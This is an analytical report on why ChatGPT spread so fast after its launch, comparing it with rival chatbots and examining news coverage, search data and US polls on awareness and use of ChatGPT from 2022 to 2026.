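The example of BlenderBot 3 suggests that being a free chat website was not enough to make ChatGPT spread. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022. It was free, designed for conversation, and able to search the internet, which ChatGPT at first could not do. It made the news mostly for rude remarks about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and never attracted anything like ChatGPT's audience, although Meta was far better known than OpenAI at the time. The most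 obvious difference between the two is that BlenderBot 3 made small talk, while ChatGPT could also write an essay, correct computer code or explain a contract. BlenderBot 3's audience was also limited from the start because Meta opened the website only to people in the United States.

Galactica is a weaker comparison because it was not a chatbot, was aimed at a small profession, and had little time to spread. Meta released it on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, as a tool for summarising and writing scientific text. Scientists soon showed that it produced authoritative-looking nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days. ChatGPT also made things up, as OpenAI acknowledged at launch, but users may forgive errors more readily in a general chatbot that its maker calls a preview than in a tool for scientists.

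The Decoder's launch article also mentioned Sparrow, a chatbot that Google's sister company DeepMind had trained with human feedback. Sparrow resembled ChatGPT in design, but DeepMind did not let the public use it.

| System | Free to the public | Made for conversation | Handled a wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models on the API | Trial credit only | No | Yes |
| BlenderBot 3 | Yes, in the United States | Yes | No |
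| Galactica | Yes, for three days | No | No |
| Sparrow | No | Yes | Mainly answered questions |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT was the only one of these systems with all three features. The table makes it unlikely that any one of them was enough to cause such a rapid spread. It does not show how much each contributed, because ChatGPT differed from every other system in several ways at once. It differed from the API models in its web page and price, but OpenAI had also tuned it for dialogue, so either the interface or better answers from the extra training could have been decisive. BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT had different underlying models, makers and countries of release. Since only one of the five systems was a great success, luck, such as a widely shared post in the first few days, could also explain part of the result.

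OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the causes of ChatGPT's spread. It could have put davinci-003 behind the same chat page for a random half of new visitors, or charged some of them a small fee, and then compared how many came back and how many invited others.

Even a good experiment might not have cleanly separated the causes of ChatGPT's spread, because sharing multiplies small differences. Suppose each new user's posts make five other people want to try a product, and a fraction *a* of those people can get access and then post too. Each round of newcomers is then 5*a* times as large as the one before. If *a* is 10%, a thousand users bring in 500 more, who bring in 250, and growth stops at a total of about 2,000 users. If *a* is 30%, a thousand users bring in 1,500, who bring in 2,250, and the total passes a million after 15 rounds. This would explain why screenshots of GPT-3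 led to so little growth in 2020, when most people who saw them could only join a waiting list.

The quality of the answers would also affect how many people each user's posts persuade. If that number were three instead of five and *a* stayed at 30%, growth would stop at about 10,000 users. BlenderBot 3 could therefore have ended up with a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users even if it was only moderately less appealing.

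## News coverage and searches after the launch

News outlets covered ChatGPT from the day it launched, but they published far more about it about ten weeks later, when Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots. This is why some accounts describe an immediate surge of coverage and others describe a two-month delay. The timing is relevant to whether ChatGPT became a general news story because it was popular or because of what much larger companies planned to do.

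### From the launch to the summer of 2023

The GDELT Project monitors online news around the world. Its *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows that the first articles about ChatGPT appeared on 30 November and that their number rose sharply on 4 December. The number then levelled off until 4 January, when it began to rise almost linearly. Online searches followed nearly the same pattern.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University studied coverage of ChatGPT using Media Cloud, a database of online news. According to its findings, published in Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the media took notice early, but the real increase in coverage came in January and February 2023. The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* adds some dates from the Tow Center's charts.

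| Date | Event | News coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT | First articles |
| 4 December | ChatGPT approaches a million users | Sharp rise, with a peak on 7 December |
| Mid-December to 3 January | Year-end holidays | Roughly level |
| 4 January 2023 | No single event | Near-linear climb begins |
| 23 January | Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI | Average moves to a higher level |
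| 26 January | BuzzFeed's plan to use OpenAI's technology | Climb continues |
| 6 and 7 February | Google announces Bard, Microsoft the new Bing | Highest peak of the first six months |
| May | Congressional hearing on AI | Another spike |
| June | Visits to ChatGPT fall | Mentions of ChatGPT falling by July |

The climb that began on 4 January has several possible causes. It was the Wednesday after New Year, when people were returning to schools, offices and newsrooms. In the same week, press reports said that Microsoft planned to build ChatGPT into its search engine Bing, and New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks. An article from Illinois State University found 2.4 million online mentions of ChatGPT, mostly on Twitter, and a continuous upward trend from 2 to 31 January. It also gives a "potential reach" of 84 trillion, more than 10,000 times the world's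 population, so the figure must count the same people repeatedly.

OpenAI (2023) announced Microsoft's "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" on 23 January. News reports often put it at $10 billion, but Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI* points out that Microsoft did not confirm this number, which came from an earlier report by the news site Semafor.

Three days later BuzzFeed, the website known for its quizzes, told staff that AI would become part of its core business. Its shares rose 120% that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BuzzFeed shares surge 120% on plans to embrace OpenAI* (2023). The stock had already jumped 50% on news that Meta was paying BuzzFeed to bring creators to Facebook and Instagram, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, so AI was not the only reason for the rise.

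The same report quotes BuzzFeed as saying, "we are not using ChatGPT"; the company was using OpenAI's API. Columbia Journalism Review nevertheless says BuzzFeed planned to use ChatGPT. If other journalists used the name as loosely, counts of "ChatGPT" include stories about OpenAI's technology in general.

Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, several outlets and analysts thought Google had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. Within days, Bard gave false information in a promotional video, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Eliaçık (2023) reports in *Latest news from the AI war front* that some shareholders feared Google was falling behind Microsoft.

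### Whether coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February

The Decoder reports that coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February. These dates are a reading of the chart in the Columbia Journalism Review article, whose text does not give them.

*Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, the conference version of Xian, Li and colleagues' study of 703 outlets, provides a check from a separate collection by counting articles on each topic by week. Articles on companies' development of the technology spiked in the "weeks of" 12 and 19 February. Both dates are Sundays, and some software labels a week by its last day. If the paper does the same, the first spike covers 6 to 12 February and includes both launches. If the dates instead mark the start of each week, the first spike comes a week after the launches. Week-ending dates also fit a spike in articles on regulation in the "week of" 7 May, another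 Sunday, which Xian and colleagues link to a White House meeting on 4 May.

The reported peak is therefore probably right, at least for the first six months. According to The Decoder, coverage after the peak stayed at more than twice its late-January level.

### An immediate surge or a two-month delay

The two descriptions of the coverage are compatible, because the date of a surge depends on how large a rise counts as one. In an invented example, outlets publish no articles naming ChatGPT before the launch, 100 a day from mid-December to 3 January, 400 a day by 1 February and 1,000 on 8 February. If the surge starts at the first clear rise, it dates to early December. If it starts when coverage passes a quarter of its peak, the date is 18 January, and a threshold of half the peak moves it to February. On a chart scaled to the peak, the December articles fill only the bottom tenth.

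A count of the word "ChatGPT" is also bound to surge at the launch, because the name was new to the public. Counts of articles about AI in general don't have this problem. In *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, which covers large outlets, the daily number of headlines barely rose in December. GDELT follows a much wider range of sites, including small ones, some of which may have reacted sooner.

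### Television

GDELT also searches the Internet Archive's recordings of American television news. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News* found that weekly mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT surged in January and February, fell back, and rose again in May. The business channel CNBC mentioned them more often than its competitors Bloomberg and Fox Business combined. One CNBC programme, *Squawk on the Street*, accounted for 11.6% of all mentions across six channels, according to the project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*.

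General news channels gave the subject less time. Columbia Journalism Review found that CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC did, and that both discussed its effects on education and jobs. Fox News also frequently mentioned Elon Musk and accused ChatGPT of political bias, with one host calling it a "woke superweapon".

Because of this imbalance, GDELT's totals overstate how often an ordinary viewer heard about ChatGPT. GDELT counts every mention equally, however many people were watching, and business channels have much smaller audiences than the main cable news channels. Many business-channel viewers also follow the stock market for a living or as a hobby.

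Mentions of "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" later fell on both business and general television channels, but for different reasons. From April 2023, business channels began using "generative AI" and "large language models" more, and these terms replaced some of the mentions of the two names. General channels did not adopt the new terms and covered the subject less. By April 2024, OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news, according to the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024).

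### How much the large companies contributed

The timing of the February peak suggests that Microsoft and Google did a great deal to make ChatGPT a general news story. The headlines point the same way. In *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, which covers the period from late November to the end of March, these were some of the most common words in 7,989 headlines about AI or ChatGPT:

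| Word | Times used |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,041 |
| Google | 476 |
| Microsoft | 441 |
| stock | 396 |
| OpenAI | 216 |
| Bing | 178 |
| job | 172 |

Google and Microsoft each appeared more than twice as often as OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have learned the product's name but not its maker's.

Interest was growing well before February. The rise in news coverage recorded by GDELT began 19 days before Microsoft announced its investment. Baltrusaitis (2023) reported that the score for worldwide Google searches for "ChatGPT" rose from below 1 on 30 November to 100 in the week ending 11 January. The data ended two days later, so 100 was the highest score only up to that point. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) already mentioned "widespread fears of cheating in schools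 and universities". On 26 January, before Bard or the new Bing was announced, Prakash (2023) wrote in *BuzzFeed just announced it’s going to use A.I. to start creating content* that AI was all anyone could talk about.

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* reports that the number of headlines roughly doubled each month. There were 24 a day in December and 97 a day in February, so equal growth in both steps would put January at about 46. On that estimate, about 70% of the increase came between January and February, the month Bard and the new Bing launched, but the percentage growth was about the same as in the month before.

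The February increase was also partly a result of ChatGPT's success. Google and BuzzFeed were reacting to it, and their announcements would otherwise have come later or attracted less notice. Most likely, ChatGPT became a general news story in January because people were using it, and news about Microsoft and Google then roughly doubled the coverage.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives OpenAI more credit for planning. It lists the partnership with Microsoft among three likely reasons why ChatGPT resonated so widely, and describes the original launch as a media event, a "carefully staged, high-visibility occasion". That description is hard to reconcile with accounts from OpenAI's staff, who have said that the launch was a low-key research preview and that its success surprised them. It fits Microsoft's event on 7 February much better.

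### The comparison with cryptocurrency

Columbia Journalism Review found that within six months of launching, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin did in 2021, when Bitcoin's price peaked. Bitcoin had been public for more than a decade by then. ChatGPT also got far more coverage than virtual reality and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people.

The result depends on the search term and the year. The broader term "cryptocurrency" received much more coverage than ChatGPT, especially after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Decoder notes that coverage of Bitcoin also rose well above its 2021 level when police arrested FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Coverage of ChatGPT in its first six months thus matched coverage of a Bitcoin boom, but not of the scandal that followed. The comparison is good evidence of unusually fast growth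 but weaker evidence about awareness, because much of the writing on both subjects was for investors.

### What the searches measured

Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared search interest in ChatGPT and Taylor Swift to give a sense of scale, and found that ChatGPT was ahead by late February. Datos' *Over 840 Million Searches for “ChatGPT” In January* estimates the actual number of searches. Datos sells data on web use and does not have Google's records, so its estimate is uncertain.

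Datos also reports a two million percent rise in searches in two months. That implies about 42,000 searches in November, when ChatGPT was available for only one day. Almost any successful new product would show an enormous percentage increase from such a low starting point.

The estimate of 840 million searches and Similarweb's figures for January together imply about one daily visit to ChatGPT for every two searches. Many people reach a website by searching for its name each time they visit, so the search data reflect use of ChatGPT as well as attention to it. A large part of the searches may have come from people who already knew about ChatGPT and were about to use it.

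Searches for more technical terms rose later. O'Reilly's *The ChatGPT Surge* describes searches on the company's learning platform, which sells courses and books to technology workers. Searches there for "generative AI" and "LLM" had been growing moderately, then suddenly began growing much faster in February 2023. These users may have been responding to Bing and Bard, or to employers who had just asked them to look into the subject.

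### Why the match between news and searches doesn't show a cause

The GDELT Project describes media attention and search interest as tightly coupled. This could happen in at least three ways. People may search for something after reading about it. Editors may commission articles on topics they see people searching for, because search engines bring many news sites a large share of their readers. Or coverage and searches may both respond to the same event, such as Microsoft's presentation or the start of a school term.

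Searches and articles followed similar curves, but so would any two measures that started near zero in December and climbed until February. The number of ChatGPT users rose this way, and the number of school staff meetings about cheating probably did too. Hourly data might show whether searches or articles rose first, but could not rule out a common cause.

News coverage and searches did not always rise and fall together. News coverage peaked on 7 December and searches did not, so at least one burst of articles led to few extra searches. The GDELT Project's *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest* reports that after July 2023, business channels kept mentioning "generative AI" at a steady rate while American searches for the term declined. Neither case is strong evidence, because the first lasted about a day and the second compares a few specialist channels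 with all Google users in the United States.

### Which studies can compare before and after

Several academic studies have analysed the coverage, but most include too little material from before the launch to show how much ChatGPT changed it.

| Study | Material | Period before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles mentioning AI, 18 news sites | Six months |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles on LLMs, 703 outlets | Nearly five years, but the analysis over time starts at the launch |
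| *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* | 10,902 headlines before cleaning, about 100 outlets | One week |

Ryazanov and colleagues made the only balanced comparison. They report a tenfold rise in coverage in their abstract, but their monthly averages show a sixfold rise. The increase varied widely between sites. Only about 1% of the AI articles they found on Fox News dated from the six months before the launch, while coverage on all five Indian sites grew about tenfold. Forbes, which wrote more about AI than any other site before the launch, published more than six times as much afterwards. AI coverage on BuzzFeed only tripled.

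On most of the 18 sites, between half and three quarters of the later AI articles mentioned ChatGPT. Interest had also spread to AI more generally, since the remaining articles did not mention ChatGPT. Articles also used the term "AI" more often, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8 before, which suggests AI was more often the main subject.

The headline study adds to the doubts about collecting articles through Google. Maya Karanouh, who wrote it, first tried to collect headlines by hand from Google News. The site listed at most 20 articles a day for dates more than two months old, but about 150 for recent ones. Karanouh gave up the method because it would have made recent coverage look heavier than it was. Ryazanov and colleagues used Google's ordinary search, which may not have the same limit.

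*The Impact of ChatGPT on Journalism* (Sidorenko-Bautista, Cabezas-Clavijo and colleagues, 2025) covers many more countries, but its news series starts on 5 December 2022. It compares news coverage with visits to Wikipedia's article on ChatGPT. The peaks in visits were more pronounced in English than in other languages. This is consistent with English speakers noticing ChatGPT first, although English Wikipedia also has many readers outside English-speaking countries.

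Sidorenko-Bautista and colleagues also searched the ProQuest database for a year of documents on ChatGPT and the media, and found 18,532 news items. The financial news service CE Noticias Financieras supplied 6,164 of them. Together with Business Insider, Benzinga, Dow Jones and the cryptocurrency site AMB Crypto, it supplied almost half the total. This is partly due to ProQuest's choice of sources, but the result resembles the television data. Much of the media coverage of ChatGPT was for readers interested in business and finance.

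### Criticism of the coverage

Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do. Some article counts support this. In the articles Xian and colleagues collected, companies' development of the technology was the largest topic, at 19%, ahead of regulation and security at 16%. Company development made up 38% of Indian articles, while regulation and security was the largest topic in Britain, Canada and Australia.

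*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* claims that more than 65% of the most frequent headline words were about large technology companies and their concerns. But company and product names account for only 17 of those percentage points. The rest are words such as "technology", "platform", "new" and "launch", which would be common in news about any invention.

Ryazanov and colleagues used software to classify the situations described in sentences about AI. References to people in leadership positions became 1.7 times as frequent after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT strengthened the industry's influence over the debate. However, the category includes politicians as well as executives, so the increase doesn't show whose views became more influential.

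Their other results do not look like uncritical promotion. Warnings became three times as frequent after the launch. Two people read samples of sentences about danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Vincent's criticism could still hold, because the heads of AI companies were among those giving warnings.

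Other studies found much more positive coverage. Xian and colleagues classified 66% of articles as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. They used a program trained on tweets, and their collection includes many press releases. The headline study, which also used software, found 19% negative. When Karanouh read the headlines about jobs, she counted nearly twice as many negative ones as the software had. It had scored "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. Results like these provide little evidence of how worried a human reader would have felt.

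Journalists and media researchers gave Columbia Journalism Review several explanations for the amount and style of the coverage. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed the economics of news, since advertising income had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and editors needed stories that would bring in readers from search engines. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, thought journalists gave ChatGPT so much attention partly because a program that writes could affect their own work. Felix Simon, of the Oxford Internet Institute, saw a familiar cycle in which extreme hopes and fears give way to more careful reporting after a few months.

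*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) argues from a close reading of news reports that hype in the coverage helped lead students to adopt generative AI. A close reading can show that the coverage was enthusiastic, but determining why students tried ChatGPT would require asking them or comparing students who had seen different amounts of coverage.

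Burrell also objected to articles that credit chatbots with thinking or knowing, such as the New York Times story whose headline quoted the Bing chatbot saying it wanted to be alive. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences giving AI the role of a thinker or speaker fell from 3.2% to 2.3% after the launch. Much of the fall comes from one type of story popular in 2022, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age. Without those stories, the shares would be roughly 2.5% and 2.2%. The number of sentences giving AI these roles still rose from 190 to 1,011, because the collection had many more articles about AI after the launch.

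## What polls show about who had heard of ChatGPT

American pollsters were asking about ChatGPT by January 2023. Over the next three months, the share of people who said they had heard of it ranged from 25% to 60%, partly because awareness was growing and partly because the questions differed. Together, the polls suggest that the share of American adults who had heard of ChatGPT reached 50% between late January and early May 2023, most likely in February.

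### Awareness of AI around the launch

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 11,004 adults from 12 to 18 December 2022, two weeks after the launch. It drew them from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. The survey provides a baseline for awareness of AI, but Pew did not ask about ChatGPT by name until the following March. According to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 119*, 26% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 15% nothing at all. In total, 85% had heard of AI; *Validating an Instrument for Teachers' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Education* incorrectly gives 90% for the same survey.

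Fewer people had heard of AI that writes news articles (33%) than of AI that makes pictures from typed keywords (44%). Pew asked half of its sample about AI that writes news articles, and 8% had heard a lot about it, 25% a little and 66% nothing. It asked the other half about AI that makes pictures, and 15% had heard a lot, 29% a little and 55% nothing. Apparently, more of the public had heard of the image generators of 2022 than of GPT-2 and its successors, which had been in the news for nearly four years. The question about writing covered only news articles, though, so someone who had heard only of a program that writes school essays might have answered "nothing".

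Even 33% may be too high for news writing. In the same survey, 21% said they had heard at least a little about AI predicting the structure of proteins in cells, and 22% about AI deciding how much pain medication patients get. Some of them may have said "a little" only because AI seemed to be everywhere. If all the claims about proteins were false, and people over-claimed at the same rate about news writing, the true share for news writing would be about 15%. Some of the protein claims were surely true, so the real figure probably lies between 15% and 33%.

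Some of those people may have learned about AI writing from ChatGPT, which had been public for 12 days when the survey began. Probably few did, because most of the coverage came later. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* mentions a "flurry of articles" about ChatGPT and similar programs in the two months after the survey.

Most Americans had heard of AI three years before the first GPT model. In a Monmouth University poll in April 2015, 70% had heard the term "artificial intelligence" and 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. When Monmouth asked the same questions in January 2023, those shares had risen to 91% and 35%. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%. Because the polls were nearly eight years apart, they don't show when the increases happened.

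### The first polls about ChatGPT

Six months after ChatGPT's release, the American polling company CivicScience reported that 46% of adults had not heard of it, down from 75% at the start of the year. In late January, YouGov asked a panel of volunteers whether they had heard of ChatGPT for its *Daily Survey* (2023), and Monmouth telephoned a random sample in the same week. The University of Texas/Texas Politics Project's *Texas Statewide Survey* (2023) followed in February. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* and Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* give the results of two national polls from March. Colton (2023), in *Older generations trail the nation on AI know-how*, reported a Fox News poll from April.

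| Dates in 2023 | Pollster | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | CivicScience | Not stated | Adults, number not stated | 25% had heard of it |
| 24–27 January | YouGov | How much heard about ChatGPT, with a short description | 1,000 adult citizens, online volunteers | 46% had heard of it, 13% a lot |
| 26–30 January | Monmouth | Whether heard of AI products "such as ChatGPT" | 805 adults, random, by telephone | 60% yes |
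| 10–21 February | Texas Politics Project | How much heard in the news about ChatGPT | 1,200 registered voters in Texas, online volunteers | 60% had heard of it, 14% a lot |
| 13–19 March | Pew | How much heard about ChatGPT, with a short description | 10,701 adults, random, online | 58% had heard of it, 18% a lot |
| 20–23 March | Marist | How much heard about ChatGPT, after an introduction to AI | 1,327 adults | 38% had heard a great deal or a good amount |
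| 21–24 April | Fox News | Whether familiar with AI technology such as ChatGPT | 1,004 registered voters, random, by telephone | About half familiar |
| About the end of May | CivicScience | Not stated | Adults, number not stated | 54% had heard of it |

The Texas poll also asked about other news. It took place during and just after the peak in coverage of ChatGPT, yet 40% of voters had heard nothing about it, the highest figure for any of the 16 subjects on the pollster's two lists. By comparison, 37% had heard nothing about committee assignments in the Texas Legislature. But more voters had heard a lot about ChatGPT (14%) than about the committee assignments (9%).

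The Texas result also depends on how awareness is defined. The 21% of voters who chose "not very much" count as aware here because they had heard something. Excluding them would lower the figure from 60% to 40%.

Marist reported "a little" and "nothing at all" as one figure, 62%, so its poll does not show how many people had heard of ChatGPT at all. Readers could easily take its headline, which described ChatGPT as "Known to Nearly Four in Ten", to mean that the other six in ten had never heard of it. A week earlier, Pew had found that 42% had heard nothing about it. The share who had heard more than a little also depends on the answer choices. In Marist's poll, 38% had heard "a great deal" or "a good amount", while in Pew's, 18% had heard "a lot".

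Colton gives no overall figure for the Fox News poll, but reports that 60% of men and 42% of women were familiar with "AI technology such as ChatGPT", which puts the total at about half. This result is hard to compare with the others in the series. Asking about familiarity would tend to produce a lower figure than asking whether people had heard of ChatGPT, but including other AI technology would tend to raise it.

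News coverage influenced what pollsters asked. Pew Research Center asked about ChatGPT instead of chatbots or large language models because the product had attracted so much attention, according to its *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). When pollsters wait for a product to become famous, they miss the first weeks of growth in awareness.

### Why YouGov and Monmouth differ by 14 points

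YouGov and Monmouth polled Americans within days of each other and got 46% and 60%. YouGov's margin of error was 3.7 percentage points and Monmouth's was 5.7. The margin on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

√(3.7² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.8 points.

The gap is about twice that. If both polls had measured the same thing in the same way, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries. Growth in awareness does not explain it either, because the midpoints of the two polls are less than three days apart.

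The difference between the two polls is most likely due to their wording. YouGov asked about ChatGPT itself, which it described as a program that can generate "human-like text". Monmouth asked about "A.I. products", with ChatGPT as an example, and mentioned conversations and essays. Someone who had heard that pupils were cheating with a program that writes essays, but did not know its name, could say yes to Monmouth and "nothing at all" to YouGov. So could someone who remembered the story about LaMDA. Monmouth nevertheless reported in its press release that six in ten Americans had heard about "this product", meaning ChatGPT, which the answers cannot establish.

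The type of sample probably does not explain why YouGov's figure was lower than Monmouth's, since using online volunteers would, if anything, have made it higher.

Interviewing by telephone could have made some difference, because people may not like to tell an interviewer that they have never heard of something. Monmouth's respondents were willing to give opinions on unfamiliar products. Monmouth asked all of them whether students would use programs like ChatGPT to cheat, and only 2% said they didn't know, although 40% had just said they had not heard of such programs.

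Answers about AI in general give a rough idea of how much telephone interviewing affects the results. In December, 15% of Pew's online respondents had heard nothing about AI. In late January, 13% of Monmouth's telephone respondents had heard nothing about recent developments in it. If telephone interviewing caused the whole difference, about 2 in every 15 people who would answer "nothing" online gave a different answer to an interviewer. The same proportion of the 54% who told YouGov they had heard nothing about ChatGPT would be 7 points, half the gap. But the two-point difference is well within the margins of error, so the real effect could be zero or much larger.

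False claims could explain the whole gap only if about 26% of people who had not heard of ChatGPT (14 out of 54) told Monmouth that they had. That is more than twice the rate of false claims about the best-known invented politician in the Welsh study, and higher than the British rate for the invented soft drink.

Pew's March survey supports the explanation based on wording. Pew asked a random sample about ChatGPT by name, with a description much like YouGov's, and found that 58% had heard of it. If 60% had already heard of ChatGPT by name in January, as Monmouth's figure would suggest, awareness would not have risen during the seven weeks that included the heaviest news coverage of the first half of the year. A rise from YouGov's 46% to Pew's 58% is much more plausible. A pollster could have settled the question by giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

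### When half of American adults had heard of ChatGPT

Pew's survey of 13 to 19 March is strong evidence that the United States had passed the threshold for broad public awareness by then. The sample was random and large, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The true share of people who had heard of ChatGPT would be above half unless more than 16% of those who had not heard of it said they had.

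The date when the country passed the threshold is less certain. The table gives estimates from different polls. Estimates based on two polls assume that awareness rose at a steady rate between them.

| Evidence | Half of adults had heard of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Monmouth's question about products such as ChatGPT | By 26–30 January 2023 |
| YouGov in January and Pew in March | About 11 February |
| The same, if 5% of people who had not heard of it said they had | About 21 February |
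| The same, if 12% did | About 8 March |
| CivicScience's two figures | Early May |

The second row is the best single estimate based on what people told pollsters. Awareness probably rose unevenly, because coverage peaked on 7 and 8 February. A burst of new awareness that week would make the date slightly earlier. The date is very unlikely to be much before the end of January, because YouGov's figure was still under half then, although the margin of error allows for a figure very close to half. The Texas result, 60% by mid-February, also fits an early date, but registered voters in one state may differ from all American adults.

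CivicScience's figures give a much later date, and they look low. It found that 54% had heard of ChatGPT about six months after the launch, whereas Pew found 58% in March and 72% in July. CivicScience's question or sample evidently picked up fewer people who had heard of ChatGPT, and its January figure of 25% may be too low for the same reason. Its two figures are better evidence of how fast awareness grew. By its count, awareness more than doubled in about five months.

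If people falsely claimed to have heard of ChatGPT as often as they did with the invented Welsh politicians, the true date by which half of American adults had heard of it would be up to about four weeks later. All of these estimates put that date within about five months of ChatGPT's launch.

The polls asked about ChatGPT but not about GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they do not show how many people had heard of the models behind it. Pew's March survey was already under way when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March.

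### Awareness from 2023 to 2026

Pew repeated its question word for word in three later surveys. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 164 February/March 2025* (2025) gives the answers from all four surveys. The sample sizes for July 2023 and February 2024 come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) and *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Internet Topline* (2024).

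| Survey | Sample | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10,701 | 18% | 39% | 42% | 14% |
| July 2023 | 5,057 | 24% | 48% | 27% | 18% |
| February 2024 | 10,133 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | 5,123 | 34% | 46% | 20% | 34% |

The share of respondents who had heard nothing about ChatGPT rose from 27% in July 2023 to 34% in February 2024. This is odd, because someone who has heard of ChatGPT cannot later have never heard of it. Sampling error does not explain the increase, because the margin of error on the difference is only about 2.3 points.

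People can also forget that they have heard of ChatGPT. Television mentions of OpenAI were fading by early 2024, and someone who had heard the name once or twice the previous spring could have forgotten it and answered "nothing at all" a year later. The share who had heard a lot hardly changed, and the share who had used ChatGPT rose, so the loss was mostly among people who barely knew the name. Alternatively, something about the July survey, such as the preceding questions, may have led more people to say they had heard a little. In either case, some people who answer "a little" are unsure of the name, and the total in a single survey may be unusually high or low.

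In 2026 Pew changed its question to ask about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 44% of 5,119 adults had heard a lot about them, 43% a little and 13% nothing. In August 2024, about seven in ten had heard of chatbots, including 28% who had heard a lot. These figures are not directly comparable with Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone, because some people, though probably few, could have heard of Gemini but not ChatGPT.

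In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, fewer than half of Americans had heard "a lot" about chatbots (44%) or AI in general (48%). The figure for AI had risen from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in summer 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, but barely grew in 2026. The slowdown may not be real, since Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question that year.

Naming a product in a poll question also makes it easier to recognise. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked people, without giving examples, what type of technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer was chatbots, either in general or a particular brand, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. The 29% is only a third of the share who say they have heard of chatbots, but it measures how readily chatbots come to mind, and many people who gave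 another answer knew about them.

### From hearing about ChatGPT to using it

Use came much later than name recognition. In January 2023, YouGov found that only 6% of Americans had used ChatGPT and another 17% had seen text it had generated for someone else. So about half of those who had heard of it had seen something it wrote, mostly through other people. In March, Pew found that 14% had used it for work, learning or entertainment, and Marist found that 15% had created an account. These two separate polls agree, so the figure is fairly trustworthy.

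By early 2025, 34% of U.S. adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*. The growth in use came largely from people who had already heard of it. From July 2023 to early 2025, the share of adults who had heard of ChatGPT rose by about 8 points, while the share who had used it rose by 16 points. Among those who had heard of it, the share who had used it rose from 24% to about 43% over the same period.

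In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 49% had used some AI chatbot. Pew had previously asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had used it, and had counted everyone else as not having used it. The 2026 question also listed other chatbots. These changes could explain part of the rise in ChatGPT use from 34% a year earlier, though the ten-point increase is in line with the previous year's growth. The share who had used ChatGPT was still below half, three years after half of adults had heard of it.

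Lack of awareness explains less of why people don't use chatbots than it used to. In March 2023, 86% of adults had not used ChatGPT, and about half of them had never heard of it. In February 2026, 51% did not use chatbots, but only 13% had heard nothing about them, so those people made up at most about a quarter of non-users. Lack of interest was the most common major reason non-users gave, at 60%. Less than a third said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start using one within a year.

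More people read AI-generated text than use chatbots. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, and another 10% were not sure. Users don't have to ask for these summaries, so even people with no interest in chatbots can see them.

### Differences between social groups

Young people, men and people with higher incomes heard of ChatGPT first. The table compares YouGov's January 2023 poll with the survey that Gottfried and colleagues report. It counts everyone who did not answer "nothing at all" as having heard of ChatGPT.

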